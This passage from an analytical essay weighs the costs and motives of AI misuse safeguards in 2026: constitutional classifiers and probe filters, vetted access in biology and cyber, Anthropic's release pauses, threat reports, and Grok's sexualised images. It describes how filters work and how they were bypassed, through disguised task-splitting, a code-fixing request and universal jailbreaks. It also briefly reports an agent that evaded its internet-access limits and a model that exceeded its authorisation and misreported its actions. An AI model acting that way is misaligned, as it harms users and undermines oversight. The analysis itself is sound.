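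A language model with no refusal training then writes requests covering all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translate and reword these examples, disguise some using known attack methods, and add ordinary harmless requests. They use the collection to train two smaller models, one to judge requests and the other to judge answers. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter without waiting for data from real attacks.

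The filter on answers has to work while the model is still writing, because customers see the text as the model produces it. After each token, the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set limit.

The newer version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) begins with a much cheaper check called a linear probe. As Claude writes, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers, known as activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

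*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for the activations, and the weights *w* and constant *b* are learned in training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers average the totals over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger the filter. Claude computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. By the paper's calculation for a mid-sized open model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for even a small separate filter.

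The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, which evaluates the request and the answer together. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the filter at 0.45. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers a second check, which the customer doesn't notice. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT Agent also has two stages, but the first only checks whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines which category of biological threat the answer falls into, if any, and whether to show it to the user.

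Testers found serious weaknesses in every version of these filters that the 2026 paper describes. An imperfect filter may still be useful, because making a weapon takes many steps. If a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a somewhat fuller version of this calculation, and warn that it treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which real ones are not. Even so, the calculation explains why Anthropic worries most about *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

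### How the price fell

The first prototype was unusable as a product because the researchers had put security first, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Their improved filter against chemical weapons blocked 95% of simulated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude's own refusals. This filter increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The same method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it used a broader set of rules that also covered other kinds of weapons.

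*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later designs:

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| A small filter first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
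| A probe first, then a combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest design adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The announcement also reports an 87% fall in refusals, measured from the 0.38% rate of early 2025. The improvement over the previous generation was mostly in computing, since refusals as measured in the table fell by only about a third, and two designs that need more computing had lower refusal rates than the newest one.

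If the filter cost 1% of what a company spends on running its models, a company spending $10 billion a year would pay $100 million, well above the $17.5 million from scaling down Amodei's figure. In the hypothetical example of a catastrophic attack, a developer worth $100 billion would still not buy the filter out of self-interest at that price, but one worth $1 trillion would.

In both papers, the researchers also first decided what rate of refusals they would tolerate on a public collection of chatbot conversations, then tuned the filters to stay within it. Sharma and colleagues chose the settings that caught the most attacks within such limits. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the level of protection depended on how much the researchers were willing to annoy customers. Better technology then increased the protection possible at a given refusal rate.

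### Why biology is an easy case

Filters are only one option. The Frontier Model Forum's list of safeguards against biological misuse has five groups and includes several measures that customers would be much less willing to accept than filters.

| Group | Examples | Weaknesses the Forum mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model knows | Erasing dangerous knowledge after training, or teaching the model plausible but false procedures | Erased knowledge can return, and false procedures could mislead honest scientists |
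| Shaping how it responds | Refusal training, including feedback from other AI models that apply written principles | Further training can undo it, and the principles may have gaps |
| Monitoring and intervening | Misuse filters, tracking behaviour over time, or secretly slowing down a suspicious user | Blocks some legitimate science and raises privacy problems |
| Controlling access | Staged release, identity checks, or blocking users in countries under sanctions | People can disguise who or where they are |
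| Helping others to defend themselves | Sharing information with companies that screen DNA orders, or supporting oversight of automated laboratories | Depends on what other companies and governments do |

The Forum does not rank these measures or recommend a combination, but filters have a clear commercial advantage. The newest one blocks only about one request in 2,000, and a programmer or a lawyer might never encounter it. Requests for detailed help with dangerous pathogens bring in such a small share of a general-purpose developer's revenue that it can afford to refuse most of them.

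This is no longer true when the customer is a drug company. OpenAI sorts biological requests into weapons work, high-risk research and low-risk research. The high-risk category covers any substantial help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents, and explicitly includes work on vaccines and treatments. ChatGPT Agent refuses all weapons requests. It also withholds practical detail on high-risk research from the general public, so a vaccine researcher gets an answer too general to use in the lab. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's false refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

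Both companies responded by making exceptions. OpenAI set out to build a "trusted access" programme, in which vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences get detailed answers to high-risk questions but no help with weapons. Anthropic exempts some organisations from parts of its filter after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. It offers this only to organisations it already has a relationship with, which probably suits a large drug company better than a small laboratory or a student. These exceptions recover some of the revenue that the filters would otherwise cost, but they also give a developer a financial reason to vet customers leniently. OpenAI also predicted that safety and security businesses in biology would "pencil out for investors", and its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises to equip "responsible defenders" with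 advanced capabilities.

Vetting is hard because a scientist's questions can look the same whatever the purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). There were five such cases (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The company could not tell whether the research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026, summarising a New York Times article), so it blocked the scientists knowing that it might be turning away honest users.

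### How large the danger is

Some specialists think the companies are guarding against a very unlikely event. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that biological weapons are hard to make and ineffective. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and cannot easily vaccinate their own side without giving the plan away. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable, and AI makes planning those easier too, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive than the alternatives. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She also thinks advocacy groups have incentives to dwell on worst cases, while many of the people who know most about the subject do not write about it publicly.

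A study by the non-profit Active Site, described in Transformer, gives the sceptics some support. In it, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks with the help of either a model from mid-2025 or the internet without AI. Between 5 and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the models made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. The result suggests that good written advice does not make up for missing practical skill, which Anthropic's planning trial could not measure.

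But if the two groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each finished the core tasks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models have also improved since. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists in 2025 on a test of practical virology problems designed to require laboratory experience. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, argues that much of what people call hands-on knowledge may consist of scattered facts that take a person years to connect but that a model can connect at once.

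Past attacks are also too rare to show whether lack of knowledge is what holds people back, according to Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, who puts the total at fewer than a couple of dozen. Amodei worries that many people might want to kill on a large scale but lack the ability, and that a model could supply it. Two of the experts Olvera consulted tried to estimate how many Americans could already misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research institute, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, while Michael Montague estimated 40 to 70. Sharkey assumed that only about a third of those with the technical skill would work out the method from published sources alone. If a model could teach it to the rest, his estimate would triple.

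On balance, the evidence that models from 2025 could turn a complete novice into a bioterrorist is weak. The case for concern is stronger for people who already have some training, and most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about them than about novices. Filters may not stop these people, because a resentful researcher may work for the kind of organisation that a developer exempts. OpenAI does list help for experts as a second danger that its safeguards should address. A filter that uses 1% of computing could still be worthwhile for society, even if it only slightly reduced the chance of a pandemic.

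### Why the companies paid

An attack that investigators traced to a particular model could ruin its developer, so brand risk must be part of the explanation. But a company that mainly feared embarrassment would probably have built a filter to block single alarming answers, since a journalist needs only one to embarrass a developer. Anthropic's level 3 protections are for blocking long chains of advice. The company states that they do not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, although they may do so incidentally. OpenAI similarly planned for an attacker who would have to question the model for weeks or months. These choices make more sense as attempts to prevent an attack than to avoid bad publicity.

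The announcements produced some bad headlines, such as Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), but they also earned respect from people who follow the subject. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's classification of the model a "significant step". Such approval has some value to a company that recruits safety-minded researchers or sells to cautious businesses. Warning that a model is dangerously good at biology also advertises the model.

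Little suggests that fear of liability motivated the companies. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's June 2025 statement mentions lawsuits, but a company with that motive would be unwise to publish it. The legal effect of acting early is also uncertain. A developer could cite its filter as evidence that it took care, but a plaintiff could use the developer's public statement that it could not rule out the danger as evidence that it knew about the risk.

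Expected regulation is a more plausible explanation. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted at the time of the Opus 4 launch that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models. More than a year later, Gounder found no legal guardrails behind Anthropic's decision to block the five cases. A developer that wanted to avoid binding rules would want officials to see it behaving responsibly, and OpenAI consulted American and British government testers and invited government researchers to a biodefence summit. But a working filter also shows legislators what they could reasonably require of every developer, so building one may not prevent regulation.

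The timing of these safeguards best fits the explanation that the companies believed they were needed. Anthropic had committed in advance to applying safeguards when it was unsure about the risk, and it did so even though it could have called the result of the uplift trial acceptable. OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3, a model it considered below its threshold, so it was not simply copying Anthropic. Google kept its safeguards after deciding that its model was less dangerous than it had feared.

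Practical concerns limited how far Anthropic acted on these convictions, however. Its researchers called the refusal rate of their first prototype impractically high, and the company launched filters only once it expected them to affect a narrow range of traffic. It left Sonnet 4 at level 2 because that model had scored lower. By 2026, the filters had become cheap enough that a very large developer might have paid for them purely out of self-interest. No developer has yet had to choose between blocking biological weapons requests and keeping a large part of its revenue, so nobody knows how much more money any of them would have given up.

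## Cyberattacks, restricted access and held-back releases

A general-purpose AI developer loses few customers by refusing to help with biological weapons but many more by refusing to help with hacking, because software's defenders ask a model for much the same things as its attackers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to sell their models' hacking abilities to defenders while keeping them from everyone else. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improved.

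### Why blocking costs more than in biology

People defending a program and people attacking it both search its code for flaws, and both may write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Defenders need the exploit to show that the flaw is real and serious enough to fix first. They then write a patch, whereas attackers run the exploit on someone else's computer. Security firms also attack their clients' systems, with permission, to see how far an intruder would get. The same work would be a crime without that permission, and a model cannot reliably check whether the client has given it.

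Programming is one of the main things businesses buy models for. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of one of its models to general skill in coding and reasoning. A developer would therefore struggle to remove the hacking ability without making the model a worse programmer.

Security is also a large market. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, which gives some idea of what companies would pay to avoid it. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches. If a model won't examine a bank's own code for the bank's engineers, the bank has a good reason to try a rival's model.

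Anthropic expects people who can make money from cyberattacks to work hard at getting around its safeguards. A cyber filter therefore has to withstand more effort to bypass it than a biological one, and it also interferes with many more legitimate requests.

Cyber misuse is easier to deal with in one respect, though, because defenders who find a flaw first can fix it before anyone exploits it. Giving them a model some months before attackers get anything similar can therefore prevent harm, whereas the same head start would help much less against a pathogen.

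### The restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI started first, with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for whole teams, to use its models for security work that its safeguards might otherwise interrupt. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. In April, it said it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. The ordinary models stayed on general sale, so OpenAI probably gave up little beyond the credits and the business of people unwilling to identify themselves.

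Anthropic gave up more when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to release the model generally. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

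Anthropic offered the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, under the name Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic set or changed the terms of access six times between April and October.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the model for security work | Terms |
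|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview announced | About 50 organisations | Up to $100 million in free credits, then $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing expanded | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Each must meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 released to the public, Mythos 5 to partners | Partners only, since Fable 5 passes security requests to a weaker model | $10 and $50 per million tokens for both models, with customer data kept for 30 days |
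| 12 June | Government order takes both models offline | Nobody | Older models unaffected |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Approved organisations, through Mythos 5 | A stricter filter on Fable 5 |
| 6 October | Three levels of vetted access | Security professionals who qualify | Less blocking, depending on the level |

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost by keeping Mythos Preview from the public. The $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion output tokens at list prices, but it is a poor guide to the loss because producing those tokens costs Anthropic less than it charges. Anthropic probably lost more by not selling to everyone else in the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. But partners who used up their credits would pay two and a half times what Fable 5 later cost. A restricted release can still bring in money, and a company might have chosen to sell to a few customers at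 a high price for ordinary commercial reasons.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part of the work. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also wrote that a general release of such a model would require cyber safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The difficulty was making them both strong and precise.

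Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic now described its safeguards as robust enough for general release, largely because it had made them less precise. Filters send requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the customer is told about the switch. The company acknowledged wanting to release the model quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Passing requests to a weaker model makes commercial sense, because a customer who still gets an answer is less likely to leave than one who is refused.

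Fable 5's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's newest weapons filter refused 0.05% of requests in its trial, but the two rates are hard to compare because a session contains many requests. If a session had 20 requests, each equally and independently likely to trigger the filter, a rate of 0.05% would affect about 1% of sessions. On that assumption, Fable 5's filters interrupted up to five times as many sessions. Security researchers and biologists would have noticed a much higher rate of interruptions.

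In early tests of the filters, outsiders paid to look for weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". This is a fairly clear case of a safeguard that loses business, since companies with confidential code or client records often don't want a supplier to keep copies.

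The statement responded to an American government order, issued three days after the launch, that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check nationalities quickly enough. As Anthropic understood it, the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

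A programmer might make the same request on any working day, but the government treated it as a breach. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to the Free Press Journal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the company admitted the new filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had lost almost three weeks of sales. The strictness of the filter was no longer purely a matter of self-regulation, because Anthropic had seen what the government might do if it were looser.

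### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", delaying some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company's misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause is to last until Anthropic can improve them. Anthropic sets this standard itself and decides when the filters meet it. In the same essay, he announced a separate delay to the training of the company's next model.

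The essay described other measures that would put a company at a disadvantage in a close race. Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

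Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded by calling for limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase. They argued that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, a collective action problem that OpenAI itself faces. Their proposal said little about enforcement and focused more on controlling very capable systems than on filters against hackers.

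OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable model in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American news report. The pause followed a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent got around limits on its internet access and exposed users' images.

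That same month, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them clearly what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), a Chinese review of the week's AI news, reports that some bank analysts thought the delay commercially wise, because a data leak could bring fines, claims from corporate clients and lasting distrust. OpenAI instead launched another model that was nearly as good at coding and using a computer, at a fifth of the price.

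An agent that exceeds its instructions harms the paying customer, so even a company interested only in profit would hesitate to sell it. Misuse mostly harms outsiders, so we can learn more about voluntary action against misuse from Anthropic's release pause than from OpenAI's delay, although the two looked similar in the news.

### Catching attackers afterwards

No filter stops every attacker, so developers also search their records for signs of abuse, close accounts and publish some of what they find in threat reports. These reports are among the few public sources on how criminals use models, and they also show how much harm attackers can do before they are banned.

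Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used its programming agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. He demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned him only after he had stolen the data.

In a November 2025 report, Anthropic estimated that a model did 80 to 90% of the work of a break-in. It blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, which had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The attackers told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the operation into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It probably prevented further break-ins, but some had already succeeded.

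The disguise worked because requests for help with attack and defence look alike. An investigator who can read a month of an account's traffic is more likely to detect such a disguise than a filter that checks a single request. This is the main argument for keeping customers' data despite their objections.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam and propaganda operations as well as hacking groups. It found that most attackers were using models to speed up familiar methods rather than to do anything new. This finding is only mildly reassuring because it covers only the people OpenAI caught, who may have been less skilled or less careful than those it missed. The number of bans also does not measure how many abusers remain.

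After a developer closes an account, it usually cannot see what the user does next. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a rare exception. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit a Japanese politician, and the model refused. OpenAI could have counted the refusal as a success if the user had not returned some weeks later for help editing a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

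An attacker who can move between developers needs to get past only one of them. Suppose each of four developers independently has an 80% chance of stopping a particular attacker. The probability that all four would stop him is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Sharing information about banned users would help the next developer recognize him, but it would not stop someone who switches to a downloadable model, where there is no account to close.

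Publishing the results of a thorough misuse investigation can also hurt a company's brand, because it ties the company's product to crimes that outsiders might never have traced to it. A company that doesn't investigate has nothing embarrassing to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI publish anyway, perhaps because they believe that other defenders need the information or that customers and officials will think better of them for it.

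### Caution, marketing or a shortage of computers

The most favourable reading is that a company that holds a model back gives up money to protect other people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Sceptics suspect that announcing a held-back model is also a way to advertise it, because calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is impressive. By September 2026, reporters were asking what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, as in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

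The timing gives the sceptics some support. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for developers to slow down in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares. When it announced its pauses in November, less than two weeks after the shares began trading, the share price rose by roughly 7%. Patience, an industry analyst, estimates that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. If it was still worth about that much, the rise added around $100 billion, a thousand times the value of the credits it had offered its partners.

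However, a single day's share price is weak evidence of motive. The essay also covered regulation, staffing and the training delay, and nobody can say which part investors liked. They may have thought the measures made a ruinous accident less likely, in which case they were rewarding caution. A rise after the announcement also doesn't show that Anthropic expected one.

The warnings about Mythos Preview were also substantially true. The maintainers of OpenBSD and the Linux kernel patched the flaws it found, and the partners later found thousands more. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that an accidentally leaked draft announcement had already warned that models would soon exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The draft was meant for publication, so the leak does not show what the company thought in private. An accurate warning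 can also be good publicity, but Anthropic's claims have better evidence behind them than marketing slogans usually do.

Some of what Anthropic did is hard to explain as marketing. Limiting employees' use of a model slows the company's own research and doesn't attract customers. The 30-day data policy irritated the businesses the company most wants to attract. Anthropic also seems to have paused its releases some time before telling the public, and then disclosed this in the middle of a long essay, which is an unlikely choice for a company seeking publicity.

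A shortage of computing power could also make a delay convenient, because a developer loses less revenue by waiting if its computers are already fully booked. For example, if a developer earns $1 billion a week running its existing models on fully booked computers, and a new model would earn 10% more on the same machines, holding the new model back would cost $100 million a week. If demand for the existing models kept only two-thirds of the machines busy, and the new model would fill them all, the delay would cost about $433 million a week.

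Anthropic was short of capacity when it launched Fable 5. It included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until it had enough capacity. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. OpenAI had been short of capacity too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was considering a safety pause in September, when it also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of demand.

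The shortage suggests that the pause cost Anthropic less revenue than it otherwise would have, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would choose to pause. A company with too many customers can raise its prices or limit how much each customer uses, and Anthropic had done both. It also had commercial reasons to launch new models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), in September it was considering a release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The leading companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so customers who switch during a pause may not come back.

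Amodei sees caution and self-interest as compatible. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on responsible behaviour benefiting the companies that practise it, so that others copy them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman made a related point in September when he said that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost, but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). If both men are right, voluntary safeguards spread partly through good publicity, and so may spread only where outsiders are watching.

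Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, thinks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. Its record in 2026 fits this fairly well. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks when it could have sold it. It then released Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad, because it wanted to launch soon, and tightened them after a government order. The November pause looks more like the decision to hold back Mythos Preview than the other two, but a few weeks without a launch is a modest sacrifice for a company that cannot serve all its existing customers. The pause would be much better evidence of caution if it continued after Anthropic had spare computing capacity and a rival had released something better.

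## Grok's sexualised images and the limits of bad publicity

In the first days of 2026, anyone on the social network X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to put the person in a bikini. Grok posted the result publicly underneath. Some of the people pictured were children. The images appeared under Grok's name within seconds, whereas investigators may never trace a cyberattack to a particular model. If fear of bad publicity is enough to make a developer guard against misuse, it should have made xAI prevent these images.

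Elon Musk controlled xAI, which owned X. His rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### From the first complaints to the March paywall

People had been using Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), fifteen groups asked officials that August to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and video. It was then in a separate app, which made using real photographs somewhat awkward. After these complaints, X made this easier on 29 December by giving its users a feature for altering real photographs, as The Independent reports.

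| Date (2025–26) | What xAI, X or Musk did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini | Users flood Grok with similar requests |
| 2 January | Musk laughs online at a picture of a toaster in a bikini | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
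| 8–9 January | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users | |
| 10–11 January | | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X says Grok's account will stop putting real people in revealing clothing | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 15–16 January | | Campaigners ask Apple and Google to drop the Grok and X apps; the Philippines blocks Grok |
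| 21 January – 1 February | The company promises or adds safeguards | The three Asian countries restore access; 35 American attorneys general demand changes; the European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | | French investigators search X's Paris offices; Britain's data protection regulator opens investigations |
| 19 March | xAI limits Grok Imagine to subscribers on its website and app too | |

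The restrictions had large gaps. The first invited people to subscribe if they wanted images, so the safeguard also promoted subscriptions. Non-subscribers could still digitally undress people by other routes, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). After the second restriction, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters later found Grok would make sexualised images even when the user said the subject had not consented. In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

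The attorneys general also asked xAI to let X users decide whether Grok could edit their pictures, according to the Washington State Attorney General. This setting would have used very little computing power, but it would have removed much of what made the feature popular.

### How many images there were

Three groups made the main estimates. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) uses images collected for AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the New York Times's estimate and describes the methods of the third group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's detailed counts.

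| Source of estimate | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January, collected without filtering by content | A Google model classified them; a manual check of 100 agreed | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | One AI model found women and another judged whether the image was sexual; people then checked a selection | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days |
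| CCDH | A random 20,000 of the 4.6 million made from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 of these showed children, which implies about 23,000 |

The centre's total is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women. It also counted anyone in swimwear or underwear. None of the three could establish whether the person in each image had consented, so a woman who asked for a picture of herself in a bikini would count. Such cases were probably a small minority. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of replies calling on Grok, someone else had written the original post, although that figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests.

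The estimate for children depends on only 101 images. Random sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't establish that 23,000 is a minimum or that the images meet the legal definition. The overall scale is not in serious doubt. Even the lower total, 1.8 million images in nine days, is more than 8,000 an hour. By comparison, one of the largest websites devoted to sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

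### What the scandal cost

X seems to have gained activity, at least at first. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and 4.4 million in the nine days after it. On 6 January, X's head of product said that the previous four days had seen the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and American forces had captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, which would have sent people to X anyway. Grok was the fifth most popular free app in Apple's store on the day California opened its investigation, according to Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*. Apple and Google kept the apps in their stores that month. xAI lost users to the national blocks, but these lasted between five days and about three weeks.

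Advertisers' reactions are harder to track because X was privately held and did not publish its advertising revenue. Several of the most image-conscious advertisers had already stopped spending there in 2023 after rows about hateful posts, so X had fewer such advertisers to lose over Grok's images.

Investors did not visibly punish xAI either. On 6 January, with the story in newspapers around the world, the company announced it had raised $20 billion. The investors had presumably agreed most of the terms before the scandal, so the deal is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to it. SpaceX's takeover the following month reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, and an independent buyer might have offered less.

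Musk's companies also kept much of their political goodwill in Washington, the capital that mattered most to their contracts, even if they lost some in London or Jakarta. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its formal investigation, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. Weeks later the same department designated Anthropic a national security risk in the dispute over limits on military use. The American government also joined X's challenge to a separate European fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

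With a listed company, economists can measure such losses more directly through an *event study*. They take the share's return on the day of the news and subtract the return they would have expected given how the whole market moved:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

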